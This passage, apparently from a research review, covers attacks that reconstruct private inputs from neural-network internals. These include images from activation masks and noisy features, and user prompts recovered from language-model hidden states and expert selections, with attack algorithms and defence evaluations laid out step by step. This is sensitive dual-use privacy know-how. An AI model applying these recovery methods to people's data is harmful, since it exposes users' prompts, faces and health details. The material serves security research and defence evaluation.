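| All features | 0.436 | 0.559 | 0.561 |
| Positions and values | 0.213 | 0.435 | 0.420 |
| Positions only | 0.059 | 0.428 | 0.400 |
| Shuffled blocks | 0.061 | 0.295 | 0.300 |
| Values on random positions | 0.038 | 0.145 | 0.216 |
| Random mask | 0.036 | 0.142 | 0.214 |

Erasing every value worsened the decoder's TinyImageNet score by only 0.007, but erasing the positions left it at 0.145, the same score as submitting the average picture with no leak. Relative to the random mask's score of 0.142, the true mask alone preserved about 69% of the improvement that all the features gave.

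This type of decoder suits a mask better than an unordered list of values, so its design might have caused the second result. To check, Hoefler and colleagues tried two decoders built for unordered lists, each with at least nine times as many parameters. Neither did better than the average picture, and the only one they give a score for reached 0.144.

However, the values can leak information if the phone always sends the same units. The positions then contain no information about the picture, but a decoder can learn what each value means. Hoefler and colleagues found this leakage with a fixed selection of units. The values become useless to an observer only when the observer can't tell which units they came from.

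Each position in the mask identifies a unit's feature map and its location within that map. For example, a mark might mean that a vertical edge is among the strongest patterns in the top left corner. Shuffling the maps but keeping the layout inside each one reduced SSIM to 0.136, and shuffling the locations inside each map reduced it to 0.132. The decoder therefore needs both the map and the location, and the mask contains much more information than the object's outline.

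### Why matching fails on a mask

Matching by optimisation scored 0.059 on the true mask, far below the 0.145 an observer would have scored by ignoring the leak and guessing the average picture.

When the observer has the values, the true picture gives a feature mismatch of zero, and nothing can beat that. A mask gives the search no values to match, so Hoefler and colleagues used a score that compares marked and unmarked units:

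$$-\,\text{mean of the marked activations} \;+\; \text{mean of the } k \text{ largest unmarked activations}$$

Here k is the number of marks. Lowering this score pushes the marked activations above the others, but the score can keep falling after the mask is right. Suppose the mask marks only the largest activation in the earlier layer with units for x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The true input (3, 1) has activations 3, 1 and 2, so the x₁ unit gets the mark and the score is −3 + 2 = −1. The input (6, 3) has activations 6, 3 and 3, which produce the same mask but a score of −3. The search therefore moves away from the true input even if it starts there. In the real experiment, the penalties for rough and extreme pictures limit this drift but don't guide the search to the right picture.

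The decoder reached 0.428 from the same masks, so they contain enough information for a much better reconstruction, although the decoder also benefits from having seen similar photographs. A test on faces also suggests that the score is the problem, because matching did better with shuffled masks (0.161) than with the true ones (0.076). Hoefler and colleagues note that a smoother version of the selection rule or a generative prior might help the search, but they tried neither.

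### Recognising faces from positions alone

For faces, the experiment used 48-by-48-pixel pictures from the FaceScrub collection, with 4,608 activations each. An observer reconstructed a face with the learned decoder, and a face recognition program then looked for the closest match in a gallery of 211 people. The gallery held a different photograph of each person from the one the observer was trying to reconstruct.

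| What the observer gets | SSIM | Rank-1 | Rank-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.840 | 38.4% | 63.5% |
| Positions and values | 0.754 | 24.9% | 51.3% |
| Positions only | 0.751 | 24.5% | 49.5% |
| Shuffled blocks | 0.501 | 1.1% | 12.0% |
| Values on random positions | 0.290 | 1.1% | 11.6% |
| Random mask | 0.276 | 0.6% | 2.6% |

Random guessing would give 0.47% for rank-1 and about 2.4% for rank-5. With the positions alone, the program picked the right person about a quarter of the time. That is alarming for privacy, but about three out of four reconstructions still looked more like somebody else. Even the complete features gave only 38.4%, so the small pictures and the decoder limited every version.

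The decoder might have memorised faces, because its training data could include other photographs of the same people. Hoefler and colleagues repeated the test with decoders trained on 60% of the people and evaluated only on the rest. Rank-1 fell to 20.8% and rank-5 to 45.3%. Memorisation can explain only a small part of the result, so a person doesn't need to appear in the observer's data to be at risk.

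### How general the result is

The number of similar pictures makes a large difference. With the amount of training held constant, the decoder's SSIM from TinyImageNet masks rose from 0.173 with 100 pictures to 0.414 with 100,000. Hoefler and colleagues point out that 100 pictures are enough to beat matching, though 0.173 is barely above the score for the average picture. The kind of picture matters less. A decoder trained on some categories scored 0.423 on categories left out of its training and 0.405 on those included.

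Hoefler and colleagues tested four depths of ResNet-18 and three other image networks. In every case, the positions alone did almost as well as the positions with their values. They also tried keeping only the largest 5% of values within each feature map, which hides how active the maps are relative to each other. The positions alone still scored 0.368, compared with 0.392 with the values.

Removing more units saves bandwidth much faster than it protects the picture. With 2% of the units marked, the mask takes about 0.14 bits per unit, compared with 16 for the full features, but the reconstructed picture still had an SSIM of 0.349. A drop in the server's accuracy also doesn't prove that a signal is safe, because the server may be unable to use information that a new decoder can extract.

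Hoefler and colleagues did not test systems that remove whole feature maps, keep a fixed number of units in every small group, or drop tokens from a transformer. They also calculated the sizes of the signals instead of measuring them on a real connection. Two other differences matter more for a physical leak. Their masks mark only the largest few per cent of activations, whereas the timing of a ReLU reveals which units are active at all. Their unshuffled masks also contained no errors, while a sensor would misread some units.

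### An earlier test of active units

Dosovitskiy and Brox tested something close to a ReLU mask in 2015. They replaced every nonzero activation in AlexNet's features with the same positive number and passed the result to decoders trained on undamaged features. The reconstructions from the first two fully connected layers hardly changed. In the first of these layers, virtually all the information about the picture was in the pattern of active units.

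Setting a random half of the activations to zero did more damage than erasing all the magnitudes. Dosovitskiy and Brox also tried erasing the magnitudes and removing half of the active units together. In those two layers, removing a random half made the reconstructions much worse, but removing the weakest half did little harm. An observer who misses some units therefore loses most when they include strong ones.

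At the last layer, by contrast, the decoder depended little on the five highest of the 1,000 category scores. It got most of its useful information from the small scores for categories the picture did not belong to. A service that returns only its five best guesses would therefore withhold most of what this decoder used.

These results probably understate how much information survives, because the decoders were not trained on damaged features. The results also depend on how the network was trained. Decoders for the version of AlexNet retrained for reconstruction were very sensitive to the same damage, so an observer can't assume that every network stores a picture in its pattern of active units.

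### Independent noise and redundant units

Onoo and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the features of 64 photographs and then reconstructed the photographs by matching with the deep image prior. They measured the damage as the correlation distance c between the clean and noisy features, which is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for unrelated ones. The noise needed for a given distance follows from

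$$\frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{feature variance}} \approx \frac{1}{(1-c)^2} - 1$$

At c = 0.7, the noise has about ten times the variance of the features. Any single activation then carries almost no information, but the images reconstructed from VGG-19's early layers were still nearly perfect.

For each layer, Onoo and colleagues found the largest distance at which the reconstruction stayed close to the original (a pixel correlation distance below 0.1). The table gives their averages for the first layer in each of VGG-19's five convolutional blocks. The second column is based on the usual 224 by 224 pixel images, and the last column shows the averages after applying the formula.

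| Where the noise is | Activations per pixel value | Largest tolerable distance | Noise variance relative to features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels themselves | 1 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| Block 1 | 21 | 0.81 | 27 |
| Block 2 | 11 | 0.78 | 20 |
| Block 3 | 5.3 | 0.73 | 13 |
| Block 4 | 2.7 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| Block 5 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

Redundancy explains much of this pattern. If 21 units all respond to the same pixel and each reading has an independent error of 30 brightness levels, the average of the readings has an error of 30/√21, or about 6.5 levels. Real units respond to different combinations of pixels, but an observer who fits one picture to all of them gets a similar benefit. In the first block, dividing a noise variance of 27 by the 21 activations per pixel value gives about 1.3, close to the variance the same method tolerates on the pixels themselves.

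Onoo and colleagues illustrate the geometry with a toy system of 100 units that respond to a single number, each most strongly near a different value. As the number changes, the list of 100 activations traces out a curve. Noise moves the list in all 100 directions, but only one of them runs along the curve. By picking the nearest point on the curve, the observer discards the noise in the other 99.

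The regularity of photographs also helps reconstruction. Onoo and colleagues could not recover pictures made of random pixels at any of their noise levels, even from the early layers. Tolerance varied widely between photographs in the later blocks, with a standard deviation of 0.30 around the average of 0.40 in block 4, so the average is a poor guide to any one picture.

If the system adds fresh noise on every run, an observer can also average over repeated runs of the same input. With 100 runs, reconstruction from the fifth block could tolerate a noise variance of about 26 instead of 0.26. Such repeats might occur when a user uploads the same photograph several times or a fixed camera films an unchanging room.

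Reusing the same noise for every picture prevents an observer from averaging it out, but an observer who can submit a known picture can then measure the noise and subtract it. Deriving the noise from each picture with a secret key would avoid both problems in principle. But two nearly identical pictures, such as neighbouring video frames, would still get different noise, which the observer could average out.

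### Rounding and missing units

Devices often store activations with few bits to save memory and energy. Rounding to three bits leaves eight levels, so if the activations lie between 0 and some maximum, the typical rounding error is about 4% of that maximum. This error is tiny compared with the noise that Onoo and colleagues added. Unlike noise, it is the same on every run, so averaging over runs doesn't reduce it.

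In *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, Liu and Zhu (2026) reconstructed 64-by-64-pixel faces from ResNet-50 networks with rounded weights and activations. For a shallow layer, going from full precision to an average of three bits lowered PSNR from 25.5 to 24.2 decibels and SSIM from 0.957 to 0.940. For a deep layer, SSIM fell from 0.62 to between 0.56 and 0.61, depending on how they tuned the rounded network. Rounding did little to hide the faces, but at 3.5 bits it lowered the network's own accuracy from 79% to about 71%.

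Hoefler and colleagues found a similarly small effect on TinyImageNet, where rounding all features to four bits lowered SSIM from 0.559 to 0.538. Keeping all units at low precision therefore leaked more than keeping a few at high precision.

Rounding can still defeat matching by optimisation even when it removes little information. Rounded activations change in steps, so the search has no gradient to follow, as with the bits of a mask. Liu and Zhu ran a gradient-based attack on palmprint classifiers with eight-bit arithmetic, which allows 256 levels, as many as an ordinary photograph has for each colour. In one network the gradient was exactly zero, and in the other the software could not calculate one. A smooth approximation of the steps avoids this problem, and Liu and Zhu themselves use one to tune their rounded networks.

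The number of missing units alone is a poor guide to how much information is lost. Liu and colleagues' observer, described earlier, did well with a third of the feature maps from an early layer because the maps overlap so much. Hoefler and colleagues' observer did fairly well with 5% of the units because the choice of units was itself informative. If a sensor missed a random 95% of the units, the remaining selection would not carry that extra information, and none of these experiments tested that case.

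### Defences and observers who adapt

Some defences damage the features on purpose, in the hope that the server can still use them while an observer can't. Qiu and colleagues list several, including DISCO, which removes parts of the feature maps, and NoPeek, which trains the network to produce features that are hard to invert. Another defence, Shredder, learns what noise it can add without harming the server's predictions too much.

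Liu and colleagues attacked Shredder with a diffusion model that they trained on noisy features from similar pictures:

| Pictures | SSIM without noise | SSIM with Shredder | Server accuracy without noise | Server accuracy with Shredder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | 0.952 | 0.782 | 96.8% | 92.4% |
| CelebA faces | 0.840 | 0.615 | 91.3% | 90.8% |

At these settings, the noise blurred the reconstructions, but they remained recognisable. Liu and colleagues then increased the noise until SSIM fell to 0.491 for objects and 0.159 for faces, but this reduced the server's accuracy further. Noise also contributed little to their own defence, the scrambled shares, where leaving it out raised SSIM on CIFAR-10 only from 0.432 to 0.476.

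Testing a defence against an observer who knows nothing about it can be very misleading. A decoder trained only on clean features may fail on damaged ones even if they still determine the picture. In that case, the failure disappears once the observer trains the decoder on damaged examples from a copy of the system.

Etim and colleagues propose a defence that changes pictures slightly according to a fixed, public rule. The observer uses a classifier to recognise the pictures from their Hamming weights. With the strongest version of the defence, one classifier's accuracy was 45.5% when trained on unchanged pictures and 56.5% when trained on changed ones. All five classifiers they tested recovered some accuracy when trained on changed pictures. The weaker versions barely affected even the classifiers trained on unchanged pictures. They conclude that a fixed public rule is only obfuscation,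 and suggest drawing a new secret change for every run. The obvious test for that version would be to average over repeated runs.

A secret key can protect the features better if the observer can't train with it. In one version of Liu and colleagues' defence, a key determines how the phone scrambles the features. An observer with unlimited training pictures and the right key used a decoder to reconstruct a picture with an SSIM of 0.77, so scrambling alone does not destroy the picture. With the wrong key, the same decoder got 0.19. Supporting more keys reduced accuracy, from 91.1% with 2 keys to 85.0% with 16.

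Adapting can mean something simpler than retraining. If the observer knows how much noise the defence adds, they can give less weight to the units that suffer most from it. A unit whose signal has standard deviation s, with noise of standard deviation σ, gets the weight

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With σ = 2, a unit with s = 4 gets a weight of 0.8 and a unit with s = 1 gets 0.2. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) applies this weighting to features computed from brain recordings, to detect whether a person is asleep. At this noise level, the observer scored 0.308 above a control without real information when using the weights and 0.289 above it without them, a difference within the margin of error. The noise didn't protect the information from either observer, so adapting to it was hardly necessary in this case.

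Attackers can also adapt the search itself, as Lei and colleagues did when their attack ignored the channels that a defence had removed. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which the attacker tries to recover a classifier's training data. The developers of a defence had tested it against several changes to the attack, but they had not combined a faster search with one particular loss function, and that combination exposed a weakness. The paper warns that tests with adaptive attackers remain limited and that researchers may be overestimating their defences. Work on text also needs adaptive tests, and *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) trains separate decoders on language-model features with different kinds of noise.

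Failed attacks cannot prove that a defence works, however many there are. If a defence has been tested only against decoders trained on clean features, a low SSIM is weak evidence that it works.

### Features sent over a radio link

Wireless systems called semantic communication use a neural network to turn a picture into a short list of numbers and transmit these directly as signal strengths. An eavesdropper with an antenna therefore receives intermediate features plus radio noise. *The Model Inversion Eavesdropping Attack in Semantic Communication Systems* (2023) was an early description of this threat. In the usual model, the eavesdropper receives

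$$y = h \odot z + \varepsilon$$

where z is the list of transmitted numbers, h describes how much the signal weakens or varies on the way, and ε is Gaussian noise. Engineers give the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 0 decibels, signal and noise have equal power, and at 5 decibels the signal has about three times as much.

In *Towards Secure Semantic Communications in the Presence of Intelligent Eavesdroppers*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated such a link for photographs of faces. An eavesdropper could easily reconstruct the picture at 5 decibels, even when the link's strength fluctuated randomly. The attack worked whether the eavesdropper had the weights of the sender's network or could only run it. Across the simulations, eavesdroppers succeeded more than 80% of the time. Hiding the private picture's signal inside that of a harmless picture reduced the success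 rate to zero for eavesdroppers without the hiding module. An eavesdropper who trained on pairs of hidden pictures and transmitted signals would be a harder test of this defence.

In *Diffusion-aided Task-oriented Semantic Communications with Model Inversion Attack*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compress a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph from 3,072 values to 192, and the sender adds noise before transmission. The eavesdropper who intercepts this signal has trained a decoder on noisy signals from their own pictures, so the decoder is adapted to the damage.

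At 2.3 decibels, the eavesdropper's reconstructions showed only fragments of the original photographs. A separate classifier still put 58.7% of them in the right one of ten categories, far more than the 10% expected from random guessing. The intended receiver was right in 87.3% of cases without noise removal and in up to 93.3% with it. Noise thus widened the gap between the receiver and the eavesdropper.

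On handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues also tested an earlier defence that trains the sender to make reconstructions look bad. It lowered SSIM to 0.175, but the classifier still recognised 78% of the digits. With their own system, the classifier recognised only 47%, at a slightly higher SSIM of 0.2. The eavesdropper's decoder was small and minimised squared error without a generative prior, so a stronger eavesdropper might recover more from the same signals.

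### How measurement errors differ from artificial damage

Most of these experiments damage each activation independently, but errors in a physical measurement often affect many activations at once. A drifting supply voltage, for instance, shifts all the readings taken around the same time. If the 21 readings in the earlier example each have an independent error of 30 levels and also share an error of 10, their average has an error of about 12 instead of 6.5, and taking more readings cannot bring it below 10. A shared error can, however, be easier to remove if the observer can measure the drift separately or if a decoder trained on real traces learns to recognise it.

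Artificial noise and rounding also leave every number attached to the right unit, whereas an observer with a trace has to work out which moment corresponds to which unit. Mistakes can be serious, since in the tests with Hoefler and colleagues' random positions, correct values in the wrong places were useless. A delay that is the same in every trace doesn't harm a decoder trained on such traces, but one that varies from run to run is much worse because it also makes averaging blur neighbouring units together.

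A power sensor usually measures the sum over many units working at the same time. The closest test to this reduced each mask to the number of marks in each feature map and discarded their locations. SSIM fell to 0.158, barely better than with no leak. A real power trace contains a long series of sums instead of one total per map, so it can preserve some of the layout that this test removed. How much it preserves depends on the order of the chip's computations.

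## Experiments on text: hidden states and expert selections

Text is easier to recover exactly than images, partly because an observer can replace a rough estimate with the nearest token in the vocabulary. Suppose "cat", "car" and "dog" have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0.6) and (0, 1), and the observer's estimate for "cat" is (0.9, 0.1). The estimate is 0.14 away from "cat", 0.51 from "car" and 1.27 from "dog", so the observer picks "cat" and recovers the token exactly.

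Most language models process text from left to right, so a token's hidden state, the vector that represents it after a given layer, depends only on that token and the ones before it. An observer who has the hidden states of a whole prompt can work out the first token by testing candidates, then the second, and so on. GPT-2, an early language model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are around 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Recovering the prompt one token at a time takes at most about a million trials.

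### Different prompts, different hidden states

This method only works if different tokens lead to different hidden states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that they almost always do. Let r(s; θ) be the final hidden state of the last token of prompt s in a model with weights θ. If the weights start as random numbers from a continuous distribution, and training takes any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, then with probability one

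$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. The proof has three steps:

1. For two given prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states is a real-analytic function of the weights, a particularly smooth kind of function. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, as a curve on a map has no area.
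2. The distance is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the prompts. For example, the last token can attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ. Random weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same state.
3. A gradient descent step can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without volume. The probability therefore stays at zero during training.

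The theorem requires the model's activation function to be real-analytic, which allows SiLU but rules out ReLU. It also covers only actual token sequences. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not strictly invertible, because their layers can map different arbitrary vectors to the same output.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six language models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that coincided. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end.

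### Recovering a prompt token by token

Their recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs the model's weights and the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens at one layer:

1. Start with an empty prefix.
2. Append a candidate token to the prefix and run the model up to the leaked layer.
3. If the new hidden state matches the leaked one at this position, within a small tolerance, keep the token. Otherwise try another.
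4. Repeat for the next position until the prompt is complete.

If the vocabulary is a, b and c and the prompt is "a b", the observer compares the first leaked state with the states for a, b and c, and finds that only a matches. They then compare the second leaked state with the states for "a a", "a b" and "a c", and find that the second token is b.

SIPIT uses gradients to decide which candidate tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Ten of the prompts were random tokens, so the method does not depend on the text making sense. Trying candidates in random order was just as accurate but took over an hour per prompt. The depth of the leaked layer had little effect on the running time.

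### What injectivity does not promise

The theorem guarantees that two hidden states differ, but gives no minimum distance between them. A separate result shows that SIPIT still recovers the prompt from noisy states if the error in each state is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

For example, if that gap is 0.129, the smallest distance found midway through Llama-3.1-8B, the guarantee holds up to a noise standard deviation σ of about 0.001, because the state has 4,096 numbers and independent noise moves it by about 64σ. An observer who always picks the nearest candidate can tolerate more noise, because only the component towards a wrong candidate can cause a mistake. At a σ of 0.013, the risk of a mistake is below 5% per token even if all 128,000 wrong candidates are as close as the nearest one. The actual gaps depend on the prompt, so these figures only illustrate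 the scale.

Rounding the hidden states can also destroy injectivity. If each of a state's 4,096 numbers is stored in 16 bits, the state has 65,536 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify. Possible prompts of over 3,900 tokens therefore outnumber possible last-token states, so some prompts must share a state, though these may not be prompts that anyone would write.

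Rounding the model's weights hinders recovery less. SIPIT recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with four-bit weights, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. But an observer who runs the same rounded weights reproduces the same rounding errors, so this test provides little evidence about recovery from noisy measurements, which Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work.

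The theorem also assumes the observer has the complete hidden state. It does not cover an observer who has only a mask, a sum or a set of experts that the model computes from that state.

### Shuffled hidden states

Some systems for private inference shuffle the numbers in each hidden state before a server sees them. *CENTAUR* (2024), which describes one such system, argues that a shuffle is hard to undo because 768 numbers have 768! possible orders. In its tests, a learned decoder could reconstruct the text only if at least 75% of the numbers stayed in place.

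An observer with the weights can identify a token without undoing the shuffle. They run each candidate token, sort the numbers in its state, and compare them with the sorted numbers in the leaked state. For instance, (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) are identical after sorting. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) recovered prompts almost perfectly from the hidden states of several models with public weights, and its attack still worked against various shuffles and noise defences.

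By contrast, Hoefler and colleagues' decoder could not recover anything from image activations in random positions. The results differ because an observer can test every possible next token in a text, but there are too many possible images to test them all.

Other kinds of shuffle have similar weaknesses. *DeepInvert* (2026) reports that renumbering the vocabulary offers little protection on its own, because an observer can match the renumbered vectors against a public table. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack on a shuffled cache of attention values. The observer submits repeated tokens to work out the secret transformation, then recovers a prompt's tokens and infers their order.

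### Searching at different depths

SIPIT settles one token before it moves to the next. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, instead try to recover all the tokens of a prompt at once. They developed four attacks:

- Embedding recovery adjusts the vectors at the model's input until the hidden states match the leaked ones, then replaces each vector with the most similar token.
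- Token basis selection (TBS) builds each input vector from a fixed set of directions and adjusts only their weights, within limits. This keeps the search stable in deep layers.
- The replication attack is for an observer without the weights. It identifies the public model from which the victim's model derives, trains a copy to imitate the victim's hidden states, and runs TBS on the copy.
- The generation attack trains a translation model on pairs of hidden states and text. It is a learned decoder and does not need the weights either.

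They tested the first two attacks on 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens, using a 32-layer Llama-2 model. The F1 score in the table measures the token overlap between the reconstruction and the original, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Layer | Attack | F1 | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding recovery | 88 | 53% |
| 8 | Embedding recovery | 88 | 6% |
| 8 | TBS | 83 | 48% |
| 16 | TBS | 69 | 32% |
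| 24 | TBS | 75 | 27% |
| 32 | TBS | 56 | 4% |

Scores probably fall in deep layers more because the search gets harder than because information is lost. Embedding recovery's gradients reached about 10¹² at layer 8, and its F1 fell below 8 at layer 16, where TBS still scored 69. TBS had a higher F1 at layer 24 than at layer 16, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the way the search progresses. SIPIT's perfect results at every depth, though on a smaller model, also suggest that deep layers retain the information.

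Long prompts were also vulnerable. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, TBS recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt with an F1 of 86.9. On the 25 longest prompts from each of four collections, the best settings gave average scores of 97.9 and 96.7 for the two medical collections and 92.1 and 94.5 for the two programming collections. TBS recovered none of these long prompts perfectly. Typical mistakes were "boyfriend" for "friend" and stray tokens from other languages, which a reader can often recognize as errors.

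The recovery rate also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model of similar size, TBS exactly recovered 64% of the long prompts in one programming collection and 50% in the other. Dong and colleagues suspect that a small difference in the attention blocks makes the Qwen models easier to invert, but have not tested this.

Without the weights, the replication attack did poorly, with an F1 of at most 43. The generation attack reached an F1 of 96.9 on short prompts similar to its training text and recovered 61% of them exactly. When trained on general text, it did much worse on programming tasks. When it fails, it tends to leave out whole sentences. The remaining text reads fluently, so the omission is harder to notice than a stray Russian word.

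### Noise and other defences for text

Dong and colleagues tested several defences against the generation attack at the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. They measured how useful the model remained with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. Rounding the weights to eight or four bits barely affected the attack. Adding noise to the input vectors stopped it, but only at levels where the model scored no better than guessing.

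They also tested noise meant to provide differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that changing the input changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The defence limits every number in the hidden states to between −C and C, then adds random noise whose typical size is proportional to C/ε.

As the noise decreased, the attack regained its accuracy before the model did. With C = 200 and ε = 5,000, the model lost only a little accuracy, but the attack worked as well as it did without noise. The formal privacy guarantee is meaningless at that setting because it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e⁵⁰⁰⁰. The experiment therefore shows that this way of adding noise was not useful, but it provides little evidence about a defence that could achieve a small ε without ruining the model.

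TBS could not recover meaningful text even at the weakest noise tested. An evaluation with TBS alone would have made the defence look effective, just as matching by optimisation made image masks look safe.

Dong and colleagues scored these defences by the similarity in meaning between the original and the reconstruction, as measured by another language model. When they randomly deleted at least 70% of the numbers in the hidden states, similarity stayed above 70 out of 100, while the victim model performed close to chance. But in their other tests, an attack that recovered no correct tokens scored 44, and one with a similarity of 72 had an F1 of only 43. A reconstruction that scores 70 may therefore have the right topic but mostly the wrong words.

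### Errors that the observer can detect

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also work through the prompt one token at a time, using the last layer of GPT-2. At each position, they adjust a vector freely until it produces the leaked state. They then test the tokens nearest to that vector, in order of distance, and keep the first one that reproduces the state.

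The method recovered 66.9% of ten-token web passages exactly with 1,000 adjustment steps and up to 2,000 candidates per token. Doubling the steps to 2,000 raised this to about 84%, and also allowing up to 10,000 candidates raised it to 97.5%. The last setting can require testing a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary for a single token. Most failures involved common function words, whose vectors lie close together. Words with more content, the kind an observer looking for a name or a diagnosis would want, were recovered almost perfectly.

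SIPIT recovered all the passages in a direct comparison and was at least 27 times faster. The slower method is mainly interesting because it can help detect errors. After choosing a token, the observer can run it through the model and measure the remaining mismatch. The accumulated mismatch stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for correct passages. In passages with an error, it jumped at the first wrong token and was about ten billion times higher by the end.

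An observer can therefore tell which reconstructions to trust without knowing the original. Noise would weaken this check, because even the right token would leave a mismatch about equal to the noise variance. The observer could still reject wrong tokens that cause a clearly larger mismatch.

### When only the last token's state leaks

The attacks described so far use a hidden state for every token. A system might instead expose only the last token's state, for example because it stores one vector per document. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues applies to this state, but SIPIT does not, because the observer has no hidden states to check the earlier tokens against.

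In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) attack this case with a learned decoder. A small network, the adapter, converts the leaked state into several input vectors for a second language model, which writes out the text. They trained only the adapter, on 640,000 Wikipedia passages, and tested it on 1,000 others.

For passages of 16 tokens, the reconstructions recovered about half of the words. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, ranged from 0.46 to 0.64 across four victim models, each at its most revealing layer. A language model that judged whether the topic was right gave scores between 0.86 and 0.92. One reconstruction correctly described a list of film submissions to the Academy Awards but got the identifying details wrong, changing the 37th awards to the 80th and 18 films to 14.

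As passages got longer, their reconstructions lost the original wording faster than the topic. With Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-1 fell from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64. With a smaller Llama model, ROUGE-1 was 0.30 for both 128 and 256 tokens, while the topic score remained at least 0.68. Some of the word overlap that ROUGE-1 measures must come from words such as "the" and "of", which appear in almost any passage.

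To test whether the second language model was using the leaked state or just inventing plausible Wikipedia text, Zhao and colleagues trained a version on states paired with unrelated passages. Its performance collapsed. They also tested the original version on short clinical summaries, a kind of text absent from its training. With Mistral-7B as the victim, ROUGE-1 was 0.37, compared with 0.14 for Vec2Text, an earlier method for inverting text embeddings. The reconstructions often preserved the clinical setting but sometimes contained made-up details, such as an implausible body mass index.

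An observer may need much less than a complete state to learn one particular fact. Some language models carry a running summary of the text, called a recurrent state. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports an experiment in which the observer used 8,192 numbers from this state, or 0.149% of it, to try to infer a private condition that a person had mentioned. The observer was right in 68.8% of cases in one run and 82.8% in another, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 49–55% with noise of standard deviation 1 in the Hamming weights, and to 37–42% with a standard deviation of 2.

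### Decoding text from expert selections

Expert selections reveal much less about a hidden state than its numerical values do. Two similar states can lead to the same four experts, so the injectivity of hidden states does not carry over to expert selections. Nuriyev and Kulp tested how much text an observer can still recover from these selections.

In each of its 24 layers, gpt-oss-20b chooses four experts for each token. These choices were recorded for 100 million tokens of web text, run through the model in passages of 32 tokens. Two decoders were trained on the records and tested on 10 million other tokens. One decoder, a small network, guesses a single token from the experts chosen for it. The other, a transformer, guesses all 32 tokens together from the experts chosen for the whole passage.

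| Decoder | First guess correct | Correct token in top 5 | Correct token in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 63.1% | 80.3% | 84.3% |
| Whole passage | 91.2% | 94.3% | 94.8% |

The passage decoder's first guess is correct more often than the single-token decoder's top ten guesses include the correct token, so the passage decoder must do more than choose among those ten.

Context helps partly because some word sequences are much more likely than others. It also helps because attention makes the experts chosen for a token vary with the words before it. This variation is effectively noise for the single-token decoder, but the passage decoder can use the experts chosen for later words to help infer earlier ones.

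The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the text is "The nurse checked his pulse", each word is one token, and the observer wants to identify the last token.

| What the observer uses | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| The vocabulary | 201,088 |
| Experts in the first layer | 9,000 |
| Experts in the first four layers | 150 |
| Experts in all 24 layers | "pulse", "heartbeat", "wrist" |

Suppose the experts fit these three words in the ratio 8 to 7 to 5, so they barely favour "pulse". After "The nurse checked his", the words might have probabilities of 30%, 5% and 2%. Multiplying the ratio by these probabilities gives 2.4, 0.35 and 0.1, which makes "pulse" 84% likely. The experts selected for the last word might also show that the fourth word was "his" and not "her", because the hidden state for "pulse" contains information about that word.

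Context would help much less with a random password, since the earlier words do not make one string of characters more likely than another. Nuriyev and Kulp's web text includes passwords and access keys, but they do not report accuracy for these separately. Even for ordinary text, if errors were independent, an accuracy of 91.2% per token would leave only about 5% of 32-token passages entirely correct.

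In the noise test, accuracy fell as the fraction p of randomly replaced selections rose, and the paper concludes that noise reduces reconstruction without eliminating it. At p = 10%, about 9 of a token's 96 selections would be wrong, affecting about a third of its 24 sets. The remaining selections can still narrow down the token because together they carry far more bits than are needed to identify it. However, real errors may follow a pattern, which random replacement doesn't test.

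Nuriyev and Kulp list several other gaps. They did not measure accuracy when the observer sees only some of the layers, since this would require training new decoders. Layers 1 to 7 share much of their information, so losing a few of those might not weaken the attack much. They also did not systematically study passages of hundreds or thousands of tokens, or test whether a decoder works on another model family or after someone renumbers the experts.

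### Expert selections from a real side channel

*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) inferred expert selections from measurements on a real machine. The main victim model was DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which picks 6 of 64 experts per token in each of 26 layers. The attacker's program ran on the same machine as the victim and used timing or performance counters to work out which experts were active.

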